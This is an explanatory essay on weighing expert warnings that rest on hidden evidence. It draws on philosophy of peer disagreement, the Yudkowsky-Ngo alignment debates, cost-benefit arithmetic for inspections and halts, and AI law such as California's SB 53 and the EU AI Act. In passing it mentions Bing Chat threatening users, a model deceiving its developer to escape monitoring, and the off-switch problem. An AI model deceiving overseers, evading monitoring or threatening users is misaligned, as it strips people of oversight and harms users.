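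In the second case, two detectives are investigating a crime that only Lefty or Righty could have committed. One has evidence against Lefty and the other against Righty, so each reasonably believes a different man is guilty. Then each learns that the other has evidence too. If the evidence on the two sides seems equally good, Feldman thinks both detectives should suspend judgment. The principles of rational belief, he writes, "do not include a law of inertia", and a detective who kept believing in Lefty's guilt would be favouring her own evidence merely because she had it first.

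Feldman concludes that each person must count the other's unshared evidence as well as their own, if neither has reason to think the other's is worse. A detective who knew that her colleague's only witness had a grudge against Righty could give that evidence less weight. Sometimes the other person's evidence is clearly better. In another of Feldman's examples, Early hears a forecast of rain on the six o'clock news and goes to bed, while Late stays up and hears a revised forecast of no rain. If Late disagrees with Early in the morning and says only that he heard something newer, Early should expect a dry day.

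The engineer's case resembles the detectives' if she has seen secret test results, and the window case if she is relying on intuition. But while the detectives can assume that a colleague who mentions a file has one, the researcher can't assume that the engineer has strong evidence. With the original four numbers and a starting probability of 10%, he should be only about 74% sure that she does. And even if he has no reason to think her evidence is worse than his, that doesn't give him a reason to think it is as good.

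Feldman set a high standard for dismissing the other side. He thought that to defend his atheism he would have to explain religious belief away, perhaps as the product of a psychological need, and he admitted that the theories he proposed were highly speculative. A researcher who decides that the engineer is afraid only because her colleagues are anxious is speculating in the same way, and he should ask whether his own calm colleagues might have influenced him. He can still argue for his view. Feldman thought that people might find the truth faster if they defended what seemed right to them, even while they lacked good enough reason to believe it.

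### What the researcher's own reading is worth

Kelly objected that giving equal weight to both opinions ignores the evidence behind them. Suppose two people study the same evidence, which makes a claim 20% likely. One correctly says 20% and the other says 80%. If they split the difference, both end up at 50%, although only one of them made a mistake. Now suppose the evidence makes a claim 30% likely, but one person says 70% and the other says 90%. They would both end up at 80%, and Kelly doubted that comparing two mistaken opinions could make 80% reasonable.

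Kelly also thought people should give their peers' opinions some weight. He imagined a mathematician who proves a famous conjecture alone in her study. She shows the proof to one colleague after another, and each independently says it is unsound. The proof is correct, but she should still become less confident, because she can't be certain that the mistake isn't hers. On Kelly's "total evidence view", what she should believe depends on both the proof and her colleagues' opinions.

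How much each counts varies from case to case. When friends are splitting a restaurant bill, someone who works out that each owes $43 can ignore a companion who says $450, if that is more than the whole bill. Biro and Lampert report in *"Peer Disagreement" and Evidence of Evidence* that Feldman later adopted the total evidence view too.

The likelihood calculation already allows for Kelly's point, because the public evidence determines the researcher's starting odds and the report multiplies them. A report with a likelihood ratio of 4 moves a researcher from 10% to 31%, but moves one who started at 0.1% only to 0.4%. A researcher with good grounds for starting at 0.1% can think that the engineer probably does have strong evidence and still be almost certain that she is wrong.

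However, Kelly's mathematician may find out who is right by carefully checking her proof line by line, whereas the researcher could reread the published tests for a month and learn only whether he had understood them. Kelly agrees with Feldman about cases where two people hold different evidence. If two equally good observers see different horses win a close race, Kelly thinks both should suspend judgment, because their combined evidence favours neither horse.

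The researcher should therefore separate his disagreement with the engineer about public evidence from his uncertainty about what she has seen. He can do this if she gives two probabilities, say 60% on all her evidence and 30% on public evidence alone. If his own probability from public evidence is 10%, they can argue in detail about the gap between 10% and 30%, because both have read the same papers. Her arguments might, for example, move him to 15%.

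Her hidden evidence multiplied her own odds by 3.5. If he accepted that figure, he would go from 15% to 38%. But that figure depends on her judgment of evidence he can't inspect, so he might only double his odds, which would take him to 26%. Splitting the difference between 10% and 60% would have taken him to 35%, however well or badly she had argued about the public evidence.

The argument also gives him some evidence about her judgment. If he points out that she has misread a published test and she agrees, he has some reason to think that she may have misread a secret one. But he should not conclude that she has poor judgment simply because she disagrees with him. According to Biro and Lampert, David Christensen holds that a reason for trusting a peer's judgment less must be independent of the reasoning in dispute.

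Kelly quotes Adam Elga's argument for equal weight. If someone were instead 70% confident of being right in each disagreement with an equally good judge, then after enough disagreements they would become extremely confident that they had the better record, without ever checking an answer.

### Can both sides keep their private reasons?

Some philosophers have suggested that private reasons could let both sides reasonably keep their views. Biro and Lampert mention Earl Conee's suggestion that people who seem to be peers may have different intuitions. Feldman discusses a similar idea from Gideon Rosen, who thought that if a claim still seems obvious to you after you meet someone who rejects it, that gives you some reason to keep believing it. On this view, the engineer could reasonably stay alarmed while the researcher reasonably stayed calm.

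Biro and Lampert answer that people whose intuitions differ in force have different evidence and so aren't strictly peers. Feldman's answer is more useful to the researcher. If the researcher accepts that the engineer has good evidence, he accepts that good evidence for her claim exists, and he has to take it into account. He can say only that she is sensible to rely on an intuition whose record she knows, and that he has less reason to rely on it because he doesn't know its record.

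### A reason to look again

Biro and Lampert deny that a near-peer's disagreement is evidence about the disputed question. They argue that two people with identical evidence could never disagree if they had equal ability and used it equally well. When people who are roughly equal do disagree, one of them must have better evidence or have judged it better, but the disagreement doesn't show which person that is. Biro and Lampert treat it as a reason to re-examine the evidence on both sides and look for more, so they advise the people at the window to fetch binoculars.

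Biro and Lampert also distinguish between having evidence and believing that one has it. If a respected colleague tells us he has evidence that Lyndon Johnson was behind the assassination of John F. Kennedy, we have learned only that he thinks he has it. In their variant of the detectives' case, someone called Tricky planted the evidence against Righty. The detective who suspects Lefty may be right to suspend judgment when she hears about that evidence, because she has no reason to suspect a trick. But they deny that she has gained any evidence of Righty's guilt.

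The researcher can follow only half of Biro and Lampert's advice, since he can't re-examine the engineer's secret results. They say that when the other person claims to have extra evidence, he should defer to her if he believes her and thinks her his equal in other ways, but not otherwise. In practice, this could let him change his mind as much as Feldman would. Biro and Lampert would say he had a good reason to change his mind but no new evidence. That distinction is mostly a matter of wording for anyone who counts as evidence whatever should change a claim's probability.

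More importantly, they argue that we trust an expert's unseen evidence because we have independent grounds for thinking the person is an expert, and a near-peer's disagreement doesn't give us any such grounds. An engineer who runs secret tests is more like the expert, because her job is an independent reason to think she has seen something the researcher hasn't. Someone who has read the same papers as everyone else and reports a special insight into them is much more like the near-peer, and the researcher can reasonably do little more than read the papers again.

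### Winning by claiming an insight

If reports of hidden grounds always moved peers, anyone losing an argument could win it by claiming an insight. But the other side could make the same claim. If each claim had a likelihood ratio of 4 in its own direction, the two would cancel out, so the tactic would work only against people too scrupulous to use it themselves.

A better reply is that abuse raises the false-alarm rate, which makes such claims weaker evidence. Suppose that 5% of researchers without strong evidence claim to have an insight, so that a claim has a ratio of 4 and takes a listener from 10% to 31%. Others notice that this works, and soon half of those without strong evidence are making the claim too. The ratio drops to about 1.3, and a listener who knows about the change should go from 10% to only about 12%.

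This protects only listeners who notice that the rate has risen. Those who assume it is still 5% will still update to 31%. Researchers with real insights also lose influence, since their reports now carry no more weight than anyone else's. Listeners also have to decide which group to place a speaker in, because the rate might be 50% among all researchers but 5% among those who have never made such a claim before.

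The false-alarm rate is also hardest to estimate where the objection matters most. Nobody has checked intuitions about an AI catastrophe against the outcome, so worried listeners can assume the rate is low, sceptics can assume it is high, and neither can prove the other wrong.

### "I have not figured out the homework exercises"

In September 2021, Eliezer Yudkowsky held a series of written conversations with other researchers, which MIRI published. In the first, Richard Ngo argued that AIs would probably become far better than humans at understanding the world, and at narrower tasks such as alignment research, before they became far better than humans at seeking power. Yudkowsky replied that these abilities had more in common than Ngo realised. He said that a system that learns to drive red cars will be very close to driving blue ones, whether or not anybody wants that. He added that people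 who didn't know what the abilities had in common would predictably think them more separate than they are.

Yudkowsky was asking Ngo to respond to evidence that Ngo hadn't seen. He said that people could work out which way the details would change their minds even without knowing them. This is partly right, because anyone who expects the truth to make them more worried should be more worried already. But Ngo first needed a reason to think that what Yudkowsky would teach him was true. Ngo answered that there was also a bias in the other direction, since people who don't know how abilities work tend to lump them together, and Yudkowsky agreed.

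Ngo wanted to hear the details. Yudkowsky said that he had tried to explain them to others with little success. He said it might take homework exercises to see how one structure appears in many places, and "I have not figured out the homework exercises."

Three days later, he compared the problem to Richard Feynman's story about students who had learned in class how reflected light is polarised but didn't realise that this applied to sunlight coming off water. He himself had understood the general idea only with a third example, a time-travel story he was writing. The first two, human intelligence and evolution, had not been enough. He believed he had an unusual mathematical talent for this and that most people would need more exercises than he did.

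Yudkowsky did describe one possible exercise. A student would repeatedly try to design an AI that lets people press its off switch but doesn't try to make them press it. Each design would fail, and eventually the student might see why. But the exercise requires working with expected utility, which describes a decision-maker as choosing whatever has the best average result by its own scoring. He complained that people then simply proposed an AI that didn't use expected utilities.

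Ngo offered to stop debating and try to learn, and he also tried to predict Yudkowsky's answers. When Yudkowsky asked him to guess why scientific problems would be more dangerous to hand to an AI than theorem-proving, Ngo gave roughly two of the three reasons Yudkowsky then gave. So at least part of Yudkowsky's thinking could be passed on in conversation. *A case for AI alignment being difficult* is further evidence. It restates in its author's own terms a model learned mainly from Yudkowsky, and the author expected to be pretty good at imitating his views on how hard alignment is. That shows someone can learn the model, but not that the model is true.

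Exercises can make evidence shareable. A physics student can take a polarising filter to a lake and see whether the glare dims as the filter turns, and the result doesn't depend on what the teacher thinks. The off-switch exercise has no such independent check. A student who has watched twenty designs fail and still thinks the twenty-first might work may have missed the point or may be right, and a teacher who is sure of the answer will tend to assign more exercises.

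Exercises can also select for people who already agree. Suppose 100 people start a course and 30 are inclined to agree with the teacher. If 25 of those 30 finish but only 5 of the other 70 do, 83% of the graduates agree with the teacher even though nobody has changed their mind.

A fair test would record everyone's views beforehand and randomly assign people to Yudkowsky's exercises or to an equally demanding set written by someone who disagrees with him. It would count people who dropped out as well as those who finished. If both courses tended to convert students to their author's view, the exercises would persuade people whether or not the view was correct. Both authors could also agree on questions about how new AI systems will behave, and see whose students predicted the answers better. None of this was possible in 2021, because Yudkowsky hadn't worked out the exercises, so Ngo couldn't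 have checked the hidden grounds this way even if he was willing.

Ngo did have his own reading of the public evidence. *Ngo's view on alignment difficulty* starts from the observation that AIs had met several grand challenges while being far less general than people had expected. Yudkowsky had pointed out that GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, was more general than the economist Robin Hanson had thought likely. Ngo accepted this but thought that GPT-3 also counted somewhat against Yudkowsky, because it could do some reasoning without pursuing goals of its own. In a later conversation with Ngo, Yudkowsky granted that GPT-3 was some evidence for Dario Amodei's view, which seemed close to that of Paul Christiano, a researcher who helped pioneer the training of AI from human feedback.

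Because the public evidence was mixed, Ngo had good reason to take Yudkowsky's intuition seriously but not to adopt his level of alarm. Yudkowsky also had reason to adjust his view, since Ngo and Christiano had thought hard about the problem and had intuitions of their own.

### Questions to ask the speaker

A peer should first ask what kind of grounds the speaker has. Yudkowsky had at least two kinds. He seemed willing to share his intuitions about intelligence if he could find a way, so Ngo was right to keep asking for examples. He was also reluctant to speculate in print about clever ways to build AGI, and it would have made more sense for Ngo to offer to hear those ideas in confidence.

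The peer should also find out whether the grounds bear on the question in dispute. Biro and Lampert imagine a congressman accused of taking a bribe at a hotel, who refuses to say whether he was ever there because he is hiding an affair. An engineer may likewise have a real secret about a model's hacking ability that has little bearing on human extinction.

Next, the peer should ask what the speaker would expect to see if the claim were wrong. Yudkowsky said his model of intelligence ruled out "very very little". When Ngo asked whether it ruled out dramatic progress in mathematics by an AI that didn't kill everyone, Yudkowsky said that even a fairly shallow system might prove a theorem somewhat beyond human reach. Such a proof would therefore do little to settle their disagreement. Yudkowsky was more specific about timing, and mostly expected less than five years between AGI of roughly human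 ability and AGI that could destroy the world if someone gave it more computing power.

Yudkowsky and Christiano discussed *Takeoff Speeds*, Christiano's essay arguing that AI's effects would build up gradually. Without predictions, both sides in a dispute like theirs can claim that each new development fits their view. A commenter on *paulfchristiano's Shortform*, a page of Christiano's short posts, complained that when somebody makes no prediction, "I don't know which update is correct." The commenter planned to keep updating anyway, using other people's statements as a source of hypotheses.

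A researcher who disagrees with the engineer should also be ready to say what would surprise him, and why. Yudkowsky asked Ngo what he knew, rather than was merely unsure of, that would make him surprised if alignment turned out not to be doable. Ngo called this a fair point. A researcher who can't say what would surprise him has no better claim to be believed than the engineer does.

Finally, the peer should ask who else has examined the grounds, especially whether any of them began as sceptics. Yudkowsky mentioned that he had been working with the forecaster Ajeya Cotra on a way to convey his intuitions. Ngo could have asked Cotra which of them she had come to share and which she still rejected. When the hidden grounds are secret test results, the peer can also offer to sign a confidentiality agreement and read them himself. The engineer may have good reasons to refuse him in particular.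 But if she can't name a qualified sceptic she would let read them, he should give her report less weight.

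## How policymakers should respond

A legislator who hears the engineer's warning can't question her as a fellow researcher would. A company scientist has probably told them that the same model is safe, and they can't judge what either person says about the technology. Goldman, in *Experts*, calls this the problem of a novice facing two experts. He lists five kinds of evidence that the novice might use:

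- the arguments each expert gives for their own view and against the other's
- how many other experts agree with each side
- what people qualified to judge experts think of each one, including their formal credentials
- each expert's interests and biases
- each expert's record of being right

### What is left when one expert's reasons are hidden

Novices can rarely judge expert arguments directly, even when two opposing experts set them out in full. Goldman thought novices could still learn something by watching the experts debate. If one expert answers every objection and the other leaves several unanswered, the first probably knows more, although a well-coached speaker can give the same impression.

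Hidden evidence makes a debate less informative. Suppose a company scientist, debating an engineer, says that no published test shows a model deceiving anyone. The engineer may know of an unpublished test that does but be unable to mention it, so she could lose the exchange even if she is right. A legislator should judge her by how she handles the objections she is free to answer, and should ask the scientist whether unpublished results exist.

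Agreement from other experts still helps if they have seen the evidence and could have rejected it. A hundred professors who haven't read the file can't confirm its contents, but some of them may know whether the engineer does careful work. Her job also shows whether she had access to the tests. Someone permitted to read the file is more useful than either source, because he can judge both the engineer and her evidence.

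Even when a speaker keeps their evidence secret, others can usually see the speaker's interests. Goldman cites a 1999 study of research on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of studies sponsored by nonprofits reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. Bias may not explain the whole gap, since the companies may have paid for studies of more promising drugs. But a novice can notice the gap without knowing any pharmacology. Goldman's advice to trust the unbiased expert helps only if there is one. In *Living with Ignorance*, Guerrero asks what we should do when all the experts may be biased or have different goals from ours, and suggests that this is often our situation. Legislators often face this problem with AI, since the scientist and the engineer may both have something to gain.

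Goldman thought an expert's track record might be the novice's best evidence. Few people today can work out whether there will be a solar eclipse in Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone there on the day will be able to see. Once an astronomer has made several correct predictions of this kind, people who know no astronomy can tell that she has some special knowledge. An expert with hidden evidence could build a similar record by making sealed predictions.

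A juror can't leave the courtroom to look up an expert witness's record, as Goldman admits, but a legislative committee has staff who can check the records of its witnesses. The committee could also keep a list of the predictions that companies and their critics make at its hearings, and read the list out when they return to testify.

*No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* is more pessimistic about novices. It agrees that they have little hope of settling an expert dispute themselves, but doubts that trying to judge the experts will reliably give them better justified beliefs. That would be a serious problem for a legislator who had to decide who was right before acting, but many useful measures don't require that.

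### Acting without knowing who is right

If a measure costs C and averts a loss of L, it is worth taking when the probability of the loss is greater than C/L. Suppose a catastrophe would do $100 billion of damage. An inspection that costs $2 billion is worth it if the probability of the catastrophe is above 2%. If halting work on the model would cost $20 billion, a halt is worth it only if the probability is above 20%.

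A legislator who starts at 10% should order the inspection even if nobody has reported anything, but whether to order a halt depends on the report. With the original four numbers, the engineer's report raises the probability to 31%, which is enough to justify a halt. If her false-alarm rate is 0.4 instead of 0.05, the report raises it only to 14%, which is too low to justify one.

This simple rule is too kind to the inspection, because looking at a danger doesn't avert it. Somebody has to act on what the inspectors find. The rule also leaves out the option of inspecting first and halting later. Suppose inspectors would detect a real danger 80% of the time and raise a false alarm about a safe model 10% of the time, and the government would order a halt whenever they reported danger. For a legislator at 31%, the expected cost in billions of dollars is:

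```
the inspection itself:                     2.0
halting when the danger is real:           0.31 × 0.8 × 20  = 5.0
halting because of a false alarm:          0.69 × 0.1 × 20  = 1.4
catastrophe after inspectors miss it:      0.31 × 0.2 × 100 = 6.2
total:                                     about 14.5
```

The table compares this with the other options, again in billions of dollars.

| Probability of catastrophe | Do nothing | Halt now | Inspect first |
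|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 | 20 | 4.3 |
| 10% | 10 | 20 | 7.4 |
| 14% | 14 | 20 | 8.8 |
| 31% | 31 | 20 | 14.5 |
| 70% | 70 | 20 | 27.8 |

Inspecting first has the lowest expected loss when the probability is between about 6% and 47%. At 31%, a halt is better than doing nothing, but an inspection is better than either. The legislator at 14% should also order an inspection, so they don't have to settle how reliable the engineer is.

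A report can make the most difference to someone who begins as a sceptic. A legislator who puts the probability of danger at 2% has no good reason to pay for an inspection. The engineer's report, with its likelihood ratio of 4, raises that probability to about 7.5%, which is high enough to justify an inspection but far too low to justify a halt. If the inspectors then found danger, the probability would rise to about 40%, and a halt would be worth its cost. This assumes that the inspectors run their own tests instead of rereading the engineer's results.

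A report can also help inspectors decide where to look. An agency with enough staff to examine only two of twenty models a year should probably start with the one whose engineers are worried.

The catastrophe might happen before the inspectors finish, so a short pause may be worth adding. If a year's halt costs $20 billion, a month's pause costs about $1.7 billion. Adding it to the inspection brings the total cost at 31% to about $16 billion, which is still less than that of a full halt.

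These figures also assume that a halt would avert the whole loss. If it would avert only a third, because developers in other countries would carry on, the threshold for a halt rises to 60%, and the engineer's report no longer justifies one.

Human extinction is harder to fit into the calculation. The loss is so large that C/L is close to zero, so even a very poor report would seem to justify almost any measure, but a measure can also increase the risk. If a halt might give the lead to a more reckless developer, a small chance of that matters as much as a small chance that the engineer is right. For losses on this scale, a legislator has to compare the probability of catastrophe with and without the measure, and the bare report helps little with this.

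### The case for demanding public reasons

Even if a legislator's probabilities are sensible, citizens need a way to check them. Voters can't tell whether an official used power well if the reasons for using it are secret. A company can't defend itself against evidence that nobody will describe, and outsiders can't point out that the evidence is out of date. An official who wanted to hurt a company for other reasons could also claim to have a secret warning about it.

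American courts are wary of experts who ask people to take their word for it. A leading case is the U.S. Supreme Court's *General Electric Co. v. Joiner* (1997). Robert Joiner, an electrician in Georgia, worked for years with transformer fluid, some of which contained toxic chemicals called PCBs. He developed lung cancer and sued the manufacturers. He had smoked for about eight years, but his experts testified that PCBs had probably contributed to the disease.

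The experts relied partly on studies in which researchers injected massive doses of PCBs into infant mice, which then developed a different kind of cancer from Joiner's. They also cited four studies of people. One study, of workers at a PCB plant owned by Monsanto, a company Joiner was suing, found slightly more deaths from lung cancer than expected, but the increase wasn't statistically significant.

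In *General Elec. Co. v. Joiner*, the Supreme Court found that the trial judge was entitled to exclude expert testimony. The ruling allows, but doesn't require, judges to exclude an opinion "connected to existing data only by the *ipse dixit* of the expert", meaning only by the expert's say-so. According to ELR's summary of the case for environmental lawyers, a court may decide that the gap between the data and the opinion is too great.

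The engineer's report would probably do even worse in court than the testimony of Joiner's experts, who at least named their studies. But a legislature deciding whether to inspect a model has an easier question to answer than a jury. A civil jury normally has to decide whether a claim is more likely true than not, and its verdict usually ends the matter. In the example above, an inspection is worth ordering at a probability of 6%, and the legislature can change its mind when the results come in.

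One reason for the courts' caution does apply to legislators. Goldman notes that judges screen expert testimony because they assume it will influence jurors. Legislators may be just as easily impressed, especially since people tend to overrate secret information.

Governments have made serious mistakes by relying on secret evidence. In October 2002, American intelligence agencies judged that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear programme. In February 2003 Colin Powell, the secretary of state, told the United Nations that Iraq had mobile laboratories for making biological weapons. That claim came mainly from an informant code-named Curveball, who had made it up. The United States and its allies invaded in March, and investigators later found no stockpiles of banned weapons and no active nuclear programme.

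The public couldn't see how much of the claim about the laboratories depended on one man. Some government analysts had also disputed the evidence about nuclear weapons, but the version the agencies published in October 2002 left out much of their disagreement. Anyone who asks others to trust hidden evidence should therefore say whether people who have seen it disagree.

Iraq also shows why it is better to use hidden evidence as a reason to investigate. The intelligence was a good reason to send UN inspectors, who returned to Iraq in November 2002. By early March 2003 they had found no stockpiles and no sign that the nuclear programme had restarted. The governments that invaded then chose the most drastic measure available, even though inspections were a far milder option and were already producing evidence against the case for war.

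### What a demand for reasons can cost

If officials accept only reasons that the public can follow, they may prevent experts from using what they know. In *Transparency is Surveillance*, Nguyen argues that experts often have good reasons that outsiders can't understand. A paediatrician may be able to tell at a glance that a baby needs help, but if she has to justify every decision to people without her training, she will feel pressure to do only what she can explain to them.

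The philosopher Onora O'Neill warned that pressure to justify decisions publicly leads people to invent reasons for public use. Nguyen thinks it can do more damage, by leading experts to limit themselves to actions they can defend in public, or even to forget their original aims and pursue whatever the public measures.

One of his examples is the National Endowment for the Arts, which gives public money to artists in the United States. Its critics in Congress complained that the plays it funded sold too few tickets. Ticket sales are public, so the endowment couldn't disguise them. It could choose the best of the plays likely to sell, which would rule out some good ones, or start choosing plays because they would sell. Similarly, a website that rated charities by how little they spent on overhead pushed some of them to hire too few staff to do their work well.

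The same could happen to a safety team at an AI company. If the law recognised only published test scores as a reason to delay a model, the team would spend its time on tests with simple scores. An engineer who distrusted a model that had passed every test would have no legally recognised reason to delay it. The company might also train its models to do well on those tests, which would make the scores less informative.

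This doesn't mean officials should simply trust the engineer. Nguyen is concerned with experts, and thinks transparency is usually appropriate for powerful politicians. He also accepts that close scrutiny makes most sense where people are likely to be corrupt or biased. AI companies employ real experts, but they also have a lot of money at stake.

Nguyen's gentler alternative is to have experts answer to other experts. He doesn't consider this a complete solution, because specialists in the same field can still misunderstand one another. Also, the closer the reviewers are to the people they review, the less reason the public has to trust them. A panel of former AI company staff would understand the engineer's evidence well, but many voters would suspect it of protecting former colleagues.

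Officials can keep some of the benefits of both approaches by asking different people for different reasons. The engineer can show her evidence to trusted reviewers. The official who acts on their advice can then tell the public who reviewed the evidence, how much they saw, whether any of them disagreed, and what the measure will cost. Citizens could then judge whether the official had taken reasonable care, even though they still couldn't judge the evidence itself.

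### Who controls the evidence

The companies that build AI models hold much of the evidence about how dangerous those models are, which has become a central issue in a dispute about "evidence-based" AI policy. In 2024 Rishi Bommasani and sixteen co-authors argued that a risk should meet a high standard of evidence before governments adopt "highly committal" policies to deal with it. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, replied that too high a standard can stop anyone from gathering the evidence.

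Companies decide which results to publish, and publishing bad news rarely helps them. In February 2023 Microsoft released Bing Chat, a chatbot that sometimes threatened its users. Microsoft fixed the problem but, according to Casper and colleagues, never published a report on what had caused it.

Some evidence may never be written down. Casper and colleagues quote legal advice warning companies that if an engineer emails a supervisor about a possible design fault, an opposing lawyer could use the email in court. If a company follows such advice, an engineer's public warning may be the only sign outsiders ever get of what she saw. It would be unfair to hold the lack of documents against her when her employer had discouraged her from writing them.

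Casper and colleagues also point out that tobacco and fossil fuel companies delayed regulation for years by asking for more proof, and they complain that the 2024 article didn't disclose the business ties of five of its seventeen authors. A novice following Goldman's advice should take those ties into account, but they don't show that the article's argument is wrong.

Their own proposal separates rules about what companies may do, such as a ban on a food ingredient, from rules about how they do it, such as a requirement to print nutrition facts. They accept that scientific uncertainty can be a reason to postpone a ban, but it is also a reason to require labels sooner, since labels produce information. Their fifteen goals for AI include registering powerful models, having independent experts assess the risks, reporting incidents and protecting whistleblowers.

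This fits the calculation above, in which an inspection needs much less evidence than a halt because it is less disruptive. But information rules also have drawbacks. Casper and colleagues call the downside of making companies register their models "practically negligible", which may be right for registration but is too optimistic for some of their other goals. Inspectors can raise false alarms, and detailed reports on dangerous abilities can leak.

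Required documents can also be uninformative. Staff who know that a court may read their risk reports have a reason to write blander ones, as O'Neill and Nguyen would predict. Casper and colleagues want courts to be able to compare a company's documents with its competitors'. That would make it riskier for a company to leave out a danger its competitors had recorded, but it wouldn't help with a danger that only one company had found.

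Bommasani and a larger group have since recommended testing before release, more public disclosure, and legal protection for outside researchers who study AI models in good faith. Both sides now want governments to help produce evidence as well as wait for it.

By January 2026 a similar dispute had reached the Effective Altruism Forum, a site for people who try to do as much good as they can with their time and money. *Beware of non-evidence-based argumentation* criticised forecasts that AGI would arrive soon, including *AI 2027*, for relying on stories and improvised models. The critic compared those models to local politicians' budgets for a new railway, in which supporters and opponents each choose the assumptions that give them the answer they want. The critic wanted policy to be based on rigorous studies corroborated by other studies, and thought drastic action on AI required far more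 evidence than anyone had produced.

One commenter replied that keeping things as they are is also a decision and that somebody has to spend money before better evidence can exist, and suggested requiring outside audits of companies that train very large models. The critic answered that the real alternative to spending money on AI risk was to spend it on something with proven benefits. This argument is strong when a donor is choosing between charities, but weaker against an audit that an AI company would pay for itself, because the company would not otherwise have spent that money on proven aid such as malaria nets.

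Finland has a national policy of keeping essential services running through unforeseen crises, and even the critic was happy for it to cover hypothetical AI threats, because such preparation costs little. So the critic's standard of evidence, though demanding, is lower for cheap measures. The engineer's report isn't a rigorous study and would be a poor basis for a drastic policy, but it can still be a good enough reason to spend a little money finding out whether she is right.

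### Legal routes from a warning to an inspection

In February 2025, Casper and colleagues compared AI rules in Brazil, Canada, China, the EU, South Korea, the UK and the US. By their count, only China and the EU had whistleblower protections of the kind they wanted, and only the EU required companies to report serious incidents. None of the seven fully required independent experts to assess the risks of powerful models.

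California has since acted on some of this through its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which took effect in January 2026. The Act protects employees of leading AI developers whose job is to assess or manage the risk of serious safety incidents. Their employers may not punish them for reporting certain concerns to the state's attorney general or federal authorities, or use a contract to stop them. To be protected, an employee needs reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken the Act or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe.

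The engineer would probably qualify if she runs dangerous-capability tests and can point to a worrying result. A colleague in sales wouldn't, and someone with only a bad feeling might struggle to show reasonable cause. These protections don't cover conversations with journalists, like those behind the Axios report on unreleased models.

The Act also requires developers to report critical safety incidents to California's Office of Emergency Services, normally within 15 days. A model deceiving its developer to escape monitoring can count as an incident if this shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe, but not if it happened in a test designed to bring out that behaviour. Many of the results that worry engineers come from such tests, so the company wouldn't have to report them as incidents. The largest developers do have to share with the office summaries of their assessments of catastrophic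 risk from models they use internally, but the Act doesn't create a team of state inspectors to test the models.

The EU's AI Act gives regulators stronger inspection powers. Companies whose general-purpose models pose the greatest risks must report serious incidents to the AI Office, which is part of the European Commission. The Commission can evaluate these models itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and it can demand access to them, including their source code. A panel of independent scientists can prompt an evaluation by sending the AI Office a formal alert. The original Act set these inspection powers and whistleblower protection to start in August 2026. The AI Office opened a channel for anonymous tips in November 2025.

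The European rules have gaps too. The whistleblower protection covers people who report breaches of the Act, so it may not help someone who has found a danger that breaks no rule. The Act also exempts much of the research and testing companies do before putting a model on the market. Inspectors may therefore be unable to examine a model that a company keeps for its own use, even if it is more capable than anything the company sells.

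Britain and the United States set up government institutes that can test AI models, but designed them to depend on the companies' agreement. Voluntary access can work well when a company wants its findings checked, as Anthropic and OpenAI did with their discoveries about encryption. It is much less useful to an engineer whose employer doesn't want the evidence checked.

A legislature could connect these separate arrangements by letting a qualified employee's warning justify an inspection. To discourage false alarms, it could require her to tell the inspectors in confidence which test she saw, when it took place and what the records should show. The inspectors could then demand those records and repeat the test, but publish only whether the records existed and whether the repeated test gave the same result. After a few years, the agency could count how many warnings had proved well founded,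 and legislators could use that count to decide how much weight to give the next one.
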